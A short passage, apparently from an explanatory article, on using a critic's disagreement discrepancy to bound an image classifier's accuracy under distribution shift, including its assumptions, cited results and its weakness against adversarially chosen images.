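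The bound assumes that the true labels do not increase the disagreement by more than the critic does. The bound held in nearly all of Rosenfeld and Garg's tests on a wide range of image datasets, even when accuracy fell by as much as 70 per cent. It also depends on finding a strong enough critic. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that existing training objectives can miss the largest disagreement, and they propose one that avoids this flaw.

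An attacker could violate the assumption. If an altered picture of a bird produces the features of a typical bicycle, any linear critic that accepts the label "bicycle" for typical bicycles will also accept it for the bird. The method is therefore better suited to changes such as a new camera or a new city than to an adversary who chooses the images.
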